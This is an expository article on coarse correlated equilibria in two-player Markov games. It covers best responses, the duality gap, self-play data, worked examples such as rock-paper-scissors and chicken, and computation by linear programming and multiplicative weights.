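# Coarse correlated equilibria in two-player Markov games and how they are learned from self-play data

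## Two-player Markov games: policies, values and best responses

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a rule that chooses all the players' actions together, such that no player gains by deciding beforehand to ignore it and act independently. The idea goes back to Moulin and Vial (1978). It entered the theory of learning in long games when *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used it as part of a learning algorithm. It was attractive because a computer can find such a rule in polynomial time for any single-round game, whereas nobody knows an efficient way to find a Nash equilibrium (a pair of independent policies, each best against the other) when the players' payoffs are not exactly opposed.

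A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, is played over a sequence of steps. At each step, each player picks an action, and the current state and the two actions together determine the reward and the probability of each next state. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, while in a general-sum game, each player has a separate reward. The definitions below are for zero-sum games unless stated otherwise.

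Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe the model as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's games were zero-sum, with two players and finitely many states and actions. Play had some chance of stopping at every step, which kept the expected total payoff finite (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). Shapley proved that every such game has a value and that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state.

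### The episodic game

Most of the learning theory uses Markov games with a fixed number of steps. Such a game has a finite set of states $\mathcal S$, action sets $\mathcal A$ for the maximizing player and $\mathcal B$ for the minimizing player, and a horizon $H$, the number of steps in an episode. The sizes of these sets are $S$, $A$ and $B$. Every episode begins in a state $s_1$. At step $h$, both players see the state $s_h$ and simultaneously choose actions $a_h$ and $b_h$. The maximizing player receives $r_h(s_h,a_h,b_h)$, the minimizing player receives the negative of that amount, and the next state follows the distribution $P_h(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h,b_h)$. The rewards and transition probabilities may differ from step to step.

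Papers scale the rewards differently. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, keep each reward between 0 and 1, so totals run from 0 to $H$. Xie and colleagues allow rewards from −1 to 1, which doubles the range, so an error of 0.1 is a smaller share of the range in their paper.

Games where the players alternate, such as chess, fit the same definition if we split the states into those where the maximizing player moves and those where the minimizing player moves, and let the idle player's action have no effect. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) uses this kind of split for its alternating games. Turn-based play is easier to solve because only one player has a decision to make at each state. With simultaneous moves, a player may need to randomize to avoid being predictable.

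Another common version has no last step, and a reward $t$ steps ahead counts with weight $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. The expected total is the same as if rewards were undiscounted and the game stopped with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, so this version is close to what Shapley studied.

A small game with $H=2$ will serve as the worked example from here on. The start state has these rules:

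| At the start | Minimizer plays 1 | Minimizer plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer plays 1 | pays 1/2, play moves to X | pays 0, play ends |
| Maximizer plays 2 | pays 0, play ends | pays 0, play moves to X |

At the state X the players choose once more, and then the episode is over:

| At X | Minimizer plays 1 | Minimizer plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer plays 1 | pays 1 | pays 0 |
| Maximizer plays 2 | pays 0 | pays 1 |

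At both steps, the maximizer wants the two actions to match and the minimizer wants them to differ. The definition requires every episode to last two steps, so a mismatch at the first step can lead to a third state where every pair of actions gives a reward of 0.

### Policies and their values

A Markov policy for the maximizing player, written $\pi$, gives a probability $\pi_h(a\mid s)$ for each action at each state and step. The minimizing player's policy is $\nu$, with probabilities $\nu_h(b\mid s)$. These may change with the step even when the state is the same. A policy that ignores the step as well is stationary, and Farina (2024), in the lecture notes *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, points out that stationary policies are typically not optimal in a game of fixed length, since the best action usually depends on how much time remains. (In the small game the distinction disappears, because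 X can only occur at step 2.)

A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened in the episode so far. At X, for instance, a player with such a policy could act one way after (1,1) and another way after (2,2). Bai and colleagues also let the policy use a random number shared by all steps, so a player can toss a coin before the episode and follow one of two complete plans depending on the result. This generality is useful because their own learning algorithms return policies of this kind.

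Under $\pi$ and $\nu$ the players randomize independently. A joint policy $\sigma$, such as a coarse correlated equilibrium, allows their actions to be correlated. As *V-Learning* (2021) notes, it must specify a probability $\sigma_h(a,b\mid s)$ for every pair of actions at each state and step, which takes $AB$ numbers instead of $A+B$. Summing $\sigma_h(a,b\mid s)$ over $b$ gives the maximizer's marginal policy, and summing over $a$ gives the minimizer's.

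The value $V_h^{\pi,\nu}(s)$ is the expected total reward from step $h$ to the end, starting in state $s$, when the players follow $\pi$ and $\nu$. The action value $Q_h^{\pi,\nu}(s,a,b)$ is the same expectation when the players first take the actions $a$ and $b$ and only then return to their policies. For Markov policies each determines the other through the Bellman equations:

$$Q_h^{\pi,\nu}(s,a,b)=r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{h+1}^{\pi,\nu}(s')$$

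$$V_h^{\pi,\nu}(s)=\sum_{a,b}\pi_h(a\mid s)\,\nu_h(b\mid s)\,Q_h^{\pi,\nu}(s,a,b)$$

There are no rewards after the last step, so $V_{H+1}^{\pi,\nu}=0$, and we compute the values at earlier steps backwards from there. For a joint policy, $\sigma_h(a,b\mid s)$ replaces the product of the two players' action probabilities.

That replacement can matter a lot. Take the joint policy that picks (1,1) or (2,2) with probability 1/2 each, at the start and again at X. The players always match, so X is worth 1 and the whole game is worth

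$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12+1\right)+\tfrac12\left(0+1\right)=\tfrac54.$$

Each player's marginal policy is an even coin toss. If the two players toss their coins separately they match only half the time, X is worth 1/2, and the game is worth

$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac14\left(0+\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac38.$$

The marginals are the same in both cases, so the other $7/8$ came entirely from the correlation. The minimizing player would have no reason to correlate its actions this way.

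### Best responses

Suppose the minimizing player commits to a Markov policy $\nu$. From the maximizer's side there is no longer an opponent, only an environment with some randomness in it, and the game has become a Markov decision process, the standard one-player problem of reinforcement learning. A best response to $\nu$ is an optimal policy in that problem. Its value, written $V_h^{\dagger,\nu}$, comes from the same backward recursion with a maximum in it:

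$$Q_h^{\dagger,\nu}(s,a,b)=r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{h+1}^{\dagger,\nu}(s')$$

$$V_h^{\dagger,\nu}(s)=\max_a\sum_b\nu_h(b\mid s)\,Q_h^{\dagger,\nu}(s,a,b)$$

Swapping the roles and taking a minimum over $b$ gives $V_h^{\pi,\dagger}$, the value when the minimizer responds best to $\pi$. (Xie and colleagues write a star where the dagger stands here.)

In the small game, let the minimizer play action 1 with probability 1/4 at the start and with probability 3/4 at X. One begins at the end. At X the maximizer expects 3/4 from action 1 and 1/4 from action 2, so the best choice is action 1 and X is worth 3/4. At the start, action 1 matches with probability 1/4 and then earns 1/2 plus whatever X is worth:

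$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac34\right)=\tfrac5{16}.$$

Action 2 earns nothing immediately, but it matches with probability 3/4:

$$\tfrac34\left(0+\tfrac34\right)=\tfrac9{16}.$$

The best response is therefore action 2 at the start and action 1 at X, for a total of 9/16. A maximizer who looked only at the immediate reward would choose action 1 at the start, because its expected reward there is 1/8 instead of 0, and would get a total of 5/16.

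A policy can have several best responses. They all have the same value, as *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) notes. If the opponent's policy is Markov, some Markov policy is a best response among all policies, including history-dependent ones. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) gives the corresponding statement for games with more players and separate rewards.

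This no longer holds against a history-dependent opponent. The current state doesn't contain everything relevant to the opponent's next move, so the best response may also need to depend on history. Learning a best response can also be very hard. Bai and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for learning one against any fixed, unknown opponent would also solve "learning parity with noise", a problem considered hard enough that cryptographers have built encryption schemes on it. The game in their proof has only two states and two actions per player, but it is hard because the opponent's late moves can depend on a hidden combination of many earlier moves.

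Large games such as video games have too many states to run the recursion over all of them. Ding (2026), in the Princeton thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, reports tests on five Atari games and a volleyball game, using a separately trained opponent to try to exploit the learned policy. This opponent's payoff is a lower bound on a true best response's payoff, so a badly trained opponent makes the policy look less exploitable than it is.

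### Nash equilibrium, the value of the game and the duality gap

A pair $(\pi^\star,\nu^\star)$ is a Nash equilibrium if each policy is a best response to the other. In a zero-sum game all equilibria have the same value, and this common number is the value of the game, $V^\star$. Shapley's minimax theorem identifies it:

$$V_1^\star(s_1)=\max_\pi\min_\nu V_1^{\pi,\nu}(s_1)=\min_\nu\max_\pi V_1^{\pi,\nu}(s_1)$$

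On the left side of the equation, the maximizer announces a policy and the minimizer responds to it; on the right side, the minimizer announces first. The theorem shows that the order makes no difference, provided the players announce probabilities rather than the actions themselves. Farina adds that the equation holds whether the players choose from all policies or only from Markov ones.

The result does not follow directly from von Neumann's minimax theorem for single-round games, which needs the payoff to be linear in each player's probabilities. Here it is not, as Bai and colleagues remark: the probability of acting well at X multiplies the probability of reaching X, and the same player influences both. What rescues the argument is that the payoff is linear at any one state and step. With $V_{H+1}^\star=0$ and

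$$Q_h^\star(s,a,b)=r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{h+1}^\star(s'),$$

each state at each step becomes a single-round game with payoff table $Q_h^\star(s,\cdot,\cdot)$, and $V_h^\star(s)$ is the value of that table.

Learned policies are never exactly in equilibrium, so one needs a distance. The duality gap of a pair $(\pi,\nu)$ is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi,\nu)=V_1^{\dagger,\nu}(s_1)-V_1^{\pi,\dagger}(s_1),$$

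the result of best responding to $\nu$ minus the result of best responding to $\pi$. The value of the game always lies between these two numbers. To see why, note that $V_1^{\pi,\dagger}(s_1)$ is what the maximizer can guarantee with one particular policy, and $V_1^\star(s_1)$ is the most that any policy can guarantee, so the former cannot be larger. The same reasoning from the minimizer's side puts $V_1^{\dagger,\nu}(s_1)$ at or above $V_1^\star(s_1)$. Xie and colleagues call this weak duality. It splits the gap into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

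$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi,\nu)=g_\pi+g_\nu,\qquad g_\pi=V_1^\star(s_1)-V_1^{\pi,\dagger}(s_1),\qquad g_\nu=V_1^{\dagger,\nu}(s_1)-V_1^\star(s_1)$$

Here $g_\nu$ is how much more than the value a perfect opponent could win against the minimizer, and $g_\pi$ is how far the maximizer's guarantee falls below the value. A small gap therefore means that each policy separately guarantees a result close to the value against any opponent, and a gap of zero means that the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The hand calculation above shows that the value of the small game is at most 9/16.

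One can also split the gap at the pair's own value, $V_1^{\pi,\nu}(s_1)$. The maximizer could gain $V_1^{\dagger,\nu}(s_1)-V_1^{\pi,\nu}(s_1)$ by switching to a best response, and the minimizer could gain $V_1^{\pi,\nu}(s_1)-V_1^{\pi,\dagger}(s_1)$ by doing the same. Both splits add up to the same total, which one can measure by finding the two best responses, without knowing $V^\star$.

The average score of two policies against each other is poor evidence about their gap. Suppose play has reached X, where the maximizer always chooses action 1 and the minimizer tosses a fair coin. The average score is 1/2, the same as if both players tossed fair coins. But the minimizer could reduce the score to 0 by switching to action 2, so the gap from X onward is 1/2, whereas it would be zero if both players tossed coins.

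Terminology varies between papers, which matters when comparing published numbers. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) uses "Nash gap" and "NashConv" for the sum of both players' possible gains, and *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) treats "exploitability" and "Nash gap" as synonyms, but Xie and colleagues use "exploitability" for one player's share of the gap. Definitions of an approximate equilibrium also differ. Bai and colleagues require the whole gap to be at most $\varepsilon$, while *Simultaneous AlphaZero* requires each player's possible gain to be at most $\varepsilon$, which permits a gap of up to $2\varepsilon$. When episodes begin in different states, *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the gap over the starting states of the $K$ episodes.

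Definitions of equilibrium also differ. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026), which studies discounted games, requires that neither player can gain by deviating from any state. A zero gap at $s_1$ is a weaker condition, because the gap can be zero even when the pair plays badly in states that neither player could reach by deviating alone.

### Self-play data

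In self-play, one algorithm chooses both players' actions. At each step it draws a pair of actions from its current policies, or from a joint policy, and records the step number, the state, both actions, the reward and the next state. In an episode of the small game, the players might choose (2,2) at the start, earn 0 and move to X, then choose (1,2) at X and earn 0, which gives two entries. After $K$ episodes there are $KH$ entries, and these are the algorithm's only information about the rewards and transition probabilities. No entry contains a best response or the payoff of an action that nobody took. The data also depend on how the algorithm plays. If its two players never match at the start, it will have no data on X. Because it controls both players, it can make them match and visit X as often as needed, which neither player could do alone. Xie and colleagues call this the "offline"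 setting, although the algorithm keeps playing new episodes as it learns. Most other authors use that word for learning from a fixed record.

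## What makes a joint policy a coarse correlated equilibrium

### The inequalities at a single state

Suppose a game has one state and lasts one step. The maximizing player chooses $a$, the minimizing player chooses $b$, and their payoff matrices are $u_1$ and $u_2$. The maximizer wants $u_1(a,b)$ to be large, and the minimizer wants $u_2(a,b)$ to be small. In a zero-sum game the two matrices are equal. The definition allows them to differ because some learning algorithms keep a separate payoff estimate for each player, even when the game is zero-sum.

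Let $\sigma$ be a joint distribution over pairs of actions, with marginals $\pi$ for the maximizer and $\nu$ for the minimizer. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if it satisfies two sets of inequalities, which Xie and colleagues write in an equivalent form:

$$\sum_{a,b}\sigma(a,b)\,u_1(a,b)\;\ge\;\sum_b\nu(b)\,u_1(a',b)\quad\text{for every action }a'$$

$$\sum_{a,b}\sigma(a,b)\,u_2(a,b)\;\le\;\sum_a\pi(a)\,u_2(a,b')\quad\text{for every action }b'$$

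The left side of the maximizer's inequality is the expected payoff when both players follow $\sigma$. The right side is the expected payoff when the maximizer always plays $a'$ and the minimizer still follows $\sigma$. The minimizer's actions keep the same probabilities but are no longer correlated with the maximizer's. The minimizer's inequality is the same comparison with the direction reversed.

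Only the $A+B$ inequalities for fixed actions need to be checked, because a player who deviates to a randomized choice gets an average of the fixed actions' payoffs, which can't beat the best of them. Every inequality is linear in $\sigma$, so a mixture of two CCEs is also a CCE.

In practice one usually has an approximate equilibrium. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive UCB*, define an $\iota$-CCE for two payoff matrices $\overline Q$ and $\underline Q$:

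$$\sum_{a,b}\sigma(a,b)\,\overline Q(a,b)\;\ge\;\sum_b\nu(b)\,\overline Q(a',b)-\iota\quad\text{for every }a'$$

$$\sum_{a,b}\sigma(a,b)\,\underline Q(a,b)\;\le\;\sum_a\pi(a)\,\underline Q(a,b')+\iota\quad\text{for every }b'$$

In an $\iota$-approximate CCE, neither player can improve its expected payoff by more than $\iota$ by always playing one action instead. Setting $\iota=0$ gives an exact CCE. The algorithm keeps a high estimate of the payoffs, $\overline Q$, and a low one, $\underline Q$, and each player uses the estimate that is more favourable to it.

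Any joint distribution is an $\iota$-CCE if $\iota$ is large enough. The smallest such $\iota$ is the larger of the two players' gains from switching to their best fixed action, or zero if neither player gains. For example, suppose the rule at state X in the small game above picks (1,1) or (2,2) with probability 1/2 each. Following the rule gives a payoff of 1. The minimizer can reduce it to 1/2 with either fixed action, so the smallest $\iota$ is 1/2.

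### Rock-paper-scissors

Let a win pay the maximizer 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and suppose $\sigma$ picks only ties. Following it then pays 0, whatever the weights on the three ties. A maximizer who always plays paper wins when the minimizer plays rock and loses when the minimizer plays scissors. The expected payoff is therefore the weight on rock minus the weight on scissors. The other fixed actions work the same way:

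| Weights on the rock, paper and scissors ties | Always rock | Always paper | Always scissors | Smallest $\iota$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The game is symmetric, so the minimizer can gain the same amounts by deviating. Equal weights give an exact CCE. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, always playing paper gains 0.1 and no other deviation gains more, so $\sigma$ is a 0.1-CCE.

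### What the deviating player knows

The equal-weight rule would be hard to enforce if the players heard their instructions before deciding whether to obey. A player told to play rock would know that the other player will also play rock, and could win by playing paper. The CCE inequalities exclude this gain because they cover only deviations chosen before the player hears the instruction.

A correlated equilibrium rules out such gains too. Aumann (1974) introduced the concept in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*. Imagine a mediator who draws a pair of actions from $\sigma$ and privately tells each player only its own action. For every recommended action $a$ and every replacement $a'$, the maximizer must satisfy

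$$\sum_b\sigma(a,b)\,u_1(a,b)\;\ge\;\sum_b\sigma(a,b)\,u_1(a',b),$$

and the minimizer has the corresponding inequalities with the direction reversed. Dividing both sides by $\pi(a)$ turns the weights into the probabilities of the minimizer's actions given that the maximizer has heard $a$. The equal-weight rule fails badly: after hearing "rock", obeying pays 0 and switching to paper pays 1.

Forges and Ray (2024), in a retrospective also called *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, add up these inequalities over all recommendations $a$. The sum is exactly the CCE inequality for $a'$, so every correlated equilibrium is a CCE. They also point out that the two concepts coincide when each player has only two actions. Suppose a player considers always playing action 2 instead of following the recommendations. This changes their play only when the recommendation is action 1,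 so they gain just as much by deciding in advance as by waiting to hear the recommendation. The two concepts can therefore differ only when some player has at least three actions, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Another way to express the difference is to list the allowed deviations, as *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) does. Let $\phi(a,a')$ be the probability that a player plays $a'$ when recommended $a$. In a correlated equilibrium, no $\phi$ may be profitable. In a CCE, this only has to hold when all the rows of $\phi$ are the same, meaning that the player ignores the recommendation.

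In a Nash equilibrium the players randomize independently, so $\sigma(a,b)=\pi(a)\nu(b)$. A player's own recommendation then gives no information about the other player's action, so it doesn't matter whether the player decides whether to follow it before or after hearing it. *Correlated optimin* (2026) uses this argument to show that every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. Conversely, Xie and colleagues note that a CCE is a Nash equilibrium if the two players' actions are independent.

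In rock-paper-scissors, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, where both players mix evenly and independently. After any recommendation, a player has some action with an expected payoff of at least 0, and more than 0 unless the other player's three actions are equally likely. In a correlated equilibrium, following the recommendation must be at least as good as that action. Both players' expected payoffs are therefore at least 0, and because the game is zero-sum, both must be exactly 0. This requires every recommendation to leave the other player's three actions equally likely. The CCE inequalities are much looser and allow the rule that always produces a tie.

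### Where the ideas came from

In 1957 James Hannan studied repeated games and measured a player's regret, the difference between what the player earned and what the best single action would have earned. His work came before correlated equilibrium was defined, but small regret leads to the same inequalities. Suppose two players have played $T$ rounds, and let $\sigma(a,b)$ be the fraction of rounds in which they played $(a,b)$. The maximizer's average payoff is the left side of the CCE inequality, and the average payoff that $a'$ would have earned is the right side. If neither player's total regret exceeds $\iota T$, then $\sigma$ is an $\iota$-CCE. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives this argument for the average of the distributions that the players used in each round.

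Aumann first studied what players can achieve with random signals. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) later proved that players play a correlated equilibrium if they share the same prior beliefs and each maximizes its expected payoff given what it knows. No player has to randomize deliberately, because the probabilities can describe the other players' uncertainty.

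That paper includes a version of the game of chicken, in which each player maximizes its own payoff. Each can yield or insist. If both yield, they get 6 each. If only one insists, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both insist, they get nothing. A mediator picks one of the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, with equal probability, and tells each player only its own move. A player told to yield knows the other is equally likely to yield or insist, so its expected payoff is 4 from yielding and 3.5 from insisting. A player told to insist knows the other will yield, and prefers 7 to 6. Both therefore obey and expect 5 on average, whereas the Nash equilibrium in which both randomize gives them only $4\tfrac23$ each.

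Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, looked for the games in which correlation of this kind cannot improve on a Nash equilibrium where every action has positive probability. For this they also considered signals that players must accept or reject in advance, which gives the CCE. Forges and Ray present an example from this work, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
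|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Middle | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The only correlated equilibrium is (Top, Left), which pays 3 to each player. Equal weights on the three diagonal cells pay 4 to each, and no fixed action earns either player more than 8/3, so this is a CCE. It works only if the players commit in advance. A row player told to play Bottom knows that the column player will play Right, and would switch to Top to get 4 instead of 2. (In fact Top is better than Bottom whatever the column player does, so outside zero-sum games a CCE can make players use plainly bad actions.)

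The name "coarse correlated equilibrium" came after the concept. According to Forges and Ray, Moulin and Vial called their idea only a simple extension of Aumann's schemes. Other authors called it "weak correlated equilibrium" or rediscovered it as the "Hannan set". The current name appears in a 2004 book by Young.

### The shared random signal

Two players who randomize independently can't guarantee a tie at rock-paper-scissors. To play a correlated policy, they need a shared random signal, such as a computer-generated number $z$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They agree beforehand to assign each pair of actions $(a,b)$ an interval of length $\sigma(a,b)$, and after that they don't need to communicate. If the three ties have weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, both players play rock when $z$ is below 0.4, paper when it is between 0.4 and 0.7, and scissors otherwise.

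A shared number reveals more than a mediator's private recommendations, because each player can also look up the other's action. In chicken, a player who saw from the signal that both were assigned to yield would insist instead and get 7. The correlated equilibrium therefore requires private recommendations, but a CCE doesn't, because the players commit before they see the signal.

The timing of the signal can matter in the same way. Forges and Ray describe a game, originally due to Myerson, in which player 1 can stay out, which gives both players 3, or go in. If player 1 goes in, the players choose simultaneously. They can coordinate on an outcome that gives player 1 a payoff of 7 and player 2 a payoff of 2, or on one that gives them 2 and 7. If they fail to coordinate, both get 0. If a fair coin decides between the two outcomes after player 1 has gone in, each player expects 4.5. If player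 1 sees the coin first, the plan fails, because player 1 would rather stay out for 3 than go in for 2. But if the players must commit to the plan before the toss, it still works when the coin is tossed before player 1 moves. Player 1 expects 4.5 from following the coin and only 3.5 from the best independent plan, which is to go in and always try for the 7.

In self-play, the algorithm can give both players the signal and guarantee that they follow it. An outside opponent has no access to the signal, so a learned player facing one can use only its marginal policy.

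### Games with many steps

In a Markov game, a deviating player ignores the joint policy for the whole episode. Mao, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Õ(T^{-1}) Convergence to (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria in Full-Information General-Sum Markov Games*, define an $\varepsilon$-CCE by comparing values at the first state. For a zero-sum game with two players, the conditions are

$$V_1^{\dagger,\nu}(s_1)-V_1^\sigma(s_1)\le\varepsilon,\qquad V_1^\sigma(s_1)-V_1^{\pi,\dagger}(s_1)\le\varepsilon.$$

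Here $V_1^\sigma(s_1)$ is the value of following $\sigma$, and the other two are best-response values. In a general-sum game, the same comparison applies to each player's own reward. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ applies to the total reward over an episode, while $\iota$ applies to the payoff matrix at a single state and step.

If the players use a new signal at every step and $\sigma$ depends only on the state and step, a player who keeps following $\sigma$ plays an ordinary Markov policy. The other player then has a Markov best response, which the backward recursion from the previous section finds. But Mao and colleagues also allow the players to draw one random number $z$ at the start and use it throughout the episode. The other player's early actions can then reveal information about $z$, and so about their later actions. Mao and colleagues therefore consider all deviations that use the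 history of play, as long as the deviating player can't see the other's random numbers directly.

*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) gives a small example in which a policy that remembers past rewards earns more than any Markov policy. There is one state, two steps and two actions per player. At step 1, player 1 earns 1/2 if player 2 chooses action 1. At step 2, player 1 earns 1/2 if the two actions match. Player 2 chooses the first action by tossing a fair coin and repeats that action at step 2. Any Markov policy for player 1 matches at step 2 half the time, so it earns 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 on average. But the first reward reveals player 2's action, so a policy that remembers it can always match at step 2 and earn 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 on average.

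Suppose player 2 acts this way, player 1 chooses at random, and player 2's reward is always 0. This joint policy would look like an exact CCE if we checked only Markov deviations, but player 1 could gain 1/4 by switching to a policy with memory. Foster and colleagues don't think there is a definitive answer about which deviations to count, but they point out that policies with memory are standard in applied multi-agent learning.

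### Incentives at every state and incentives from the start

The algorithm of Qiu and colleagues uses its current estimates of the action values to find a separate $\iota$-CCE at each state and step. If the game is known, the corresponding requirement on a Markov joint policy $\sigma$ is that $\sigma_h(\cdot,\cdot\mid s)$ is an $\iota$-CCE for the matrix of action values $Q_h^\sigma(s,\cdot,\cdot)$ at every $s$ and $h$.

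This requirement also limits what a player can gain over the whole episode. Work backwards, and suppose that a maximizer who deviates from step $h+1$ onward gains at most $(H-h)\iota$ from any state. Then

$$V_h^{\dagger,\nu}(s)\le\max_a\sum_b\nu_h(b\mid s)\,Q_h^\sigma(s,a,b)+(H-h)\iota\le V_h^\sigma(s)+(H-h+1)\iota.$$

The first inequality holds because the best future value exceeds the value of following $\sigma$ by at most $(H-h)\iota$. The second follows from the $\iota$-CCE condition at the current state. The same argument applies to the minimizer. At the first step, a player can gain at most $H\iota$ by deviating, so an error of 0.01 at every state could add up to 0.5 in a game with 50 steps.

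The converse is false: a joint policy can be an exact CCE from the start and still give players a strong incentive to deviate at particular states. Suppose the first step does nothing except send play to X or to an identical state Y, with probability 1/2 each. As before, the maximizer earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The joint policy makes the players mismatch at X and match at Y, choosing between the two possible pairs with equal probability each time. Following it is worth

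$$\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac12\cdot1=\tfrac12.$$

Each player's marginal policy is a fair coin toss at both states, so the value is still 1/2 if either player ignores the joint policy for the whole episode. The maximizer could gain 1/2 by ignoring the policy at X, and the minimizer could gain 1/2 by ignoring it at Y. But neither gains by deviating from the start, because on average each player's gain at one state cancels their loss at the other.

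*Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (2019) introduces a definition that would catch this, for games described by a tree of possible moves. At each decision point, a player chooses whether to accept the next recommendation before seeing it. A player who refuses gets no more recommendations after that. In the example, the maximizer would refuse at X and accept at Y, which is worth

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot1=\tfrac34,$$

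so the joint policy fails. A stricter version, which *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) defines alongside it, lets players see each recommendation before they decide.

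## Computing an equilibrium when the game is known

If we know every reward and transition probability, we can compute a CCE without exploring the game or estimating anything from data. We solve the single-round game at each state and link the solutions across states and steps. Xie and colleagues mention linear programming and repeated play between two learners as ways to solve the single-round game.

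### A linear program for one state

The CCE inequalities are linear in the probabilities $\sigma(a,b)$, and so are the conditions that make $\sigma$ a probability distribution. A linear programming solver can therefore find a CCE directly:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & \sum_{a,b}c(a,b)\,\sigma(a,b)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{a,b}\sigma(a,b)\,\bigl[u_1(a,b)-u_1(a',b)\bigr]\ge 0\quad\text{for every }a'\\
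& \sum_{a,b}\sigma(a,b)\,\bigl[u_2(a,b')-u_2(a,b)\bigr]\ge 0\quad\text{for every }b'\\
& \sigma(a,b)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{a,b}\sigma(a,b)=1
\end{aligned}$$

The program has $AB$ variables and $A+B$ incentive constraints, so a game with 10 actions per player has 100 variables and 20 incentive constraints. The program always has a solution because, as Bai and colleagues point out, every finite game has a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is a CCE.

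We can choose the coefficients $c(a,b)$ freely. If they are all zero, any CCE is a valid solution, but in a general-sum game it can help to choose them more carefully. In the game of chicken from the previous section, equal weights on three outcomes gave each player 5. If $c$ is the players' total payoff and we maximize it, the solver puts weight 1/2 on both yielding and 1/4 on each outcome where only one yields, and each player gets 5.25. If we minimize the total instead, the solver puts weight 2/5 on each outcome where only one yields and 1/5 on both insisting, and each player gets 3.6. Both answers are exact CCEs, so a solver with no objective could return either. In a zero-sum game, the choice of $c$ cannot affect the payoff, for a reason given below.

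### Repeated play between two learners

Two players who keep adjusting to each other can also find a CCE. Let them play the same single-round game $T$ times. In round $t$ the maximizer uses the distribution $p_t$ and the minimizer independently uses $q_t$. Write $u_1(p,q)$ for the expected payoff when the players use $p$ and $q$, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the two players' total regrets. The previous section showed that low regret makes the record of play an approximate CCE. The same argument works for the average of the joint distributions that the players used:

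$$\sigma(a,b)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T p_t(a)\,q_t(b).$$

The minimizer's marginal $\nu$ is then the average of the $q_t$. Expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities, so the gain from always playing $a'$ instead of following $\sigma$ is

$$\sum_b\nu(b)\,u_1(a',b)-\sum_{a,b}\sigma(a,b)\,u_1(a,b)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\bigl[u_1(a',q_t)-u_1(p_t,q_t)\bigr]\le\frac{R_1}{T}.$$

The minimizer can likewise gain at most $R_2/T$. If neither regret exceeds $\iota T$, then $\sigma$ is an $\iota$-CCE. The players never share a random signal while they learn, and their actions are independent within each round. The correlation in $\sigma$ arises only because both players' distributions change from round to round.

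Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, is one way of playing that keeps regret low. Every action starts with weight 1, and the player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, the maximizer multiplies the weight of each action $a$ by $e^{\eta u_1(a,q_t)}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, so actions that would have done well become more likely. The minimizer does the same with a minus sign in the exponent.

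To bound the maximizer's regret, let $W_t$ be the total weight before round $t$, and suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, limits how fast the total can grow:

$$W_{t+1}=W_t\sum_a p_t(a)\,e^{\eta u_1(a,q_t)}\le W_t\,e^{\eta u_1(p_t,q_t)+\eta^2/8}.$$

The total starts at $W_1=A$, and at the end it is at least as large as the weight of any single action $a'$. Combining these facts over $T$ rounds and taking logarithms gives

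$$\eta\sum_{t=1}^T u_1(a',q_t)\le\ln A+\eta\sum_{t=1}^T u_1(p_t,q_t)+\frac{\eta^2T}{8},\qquad\text{so}\qquad R_1\le\frac{\ln A}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The step size $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln A/T}$ makes this bound smallest, and the average regret is then at most $\sqrt{\ln A/(2T)}$. To bring it down to $\iota$, the players need

$$T=\frac{\ln A}{2\iota^2}$$

rounds, with the larger of $A$ and $B$ in the formula if they differ. For 10 actions each and $\iota=0.01$ this is $2.303/0.0002$, or about 11,500 rounds, with a step size of 0.04.

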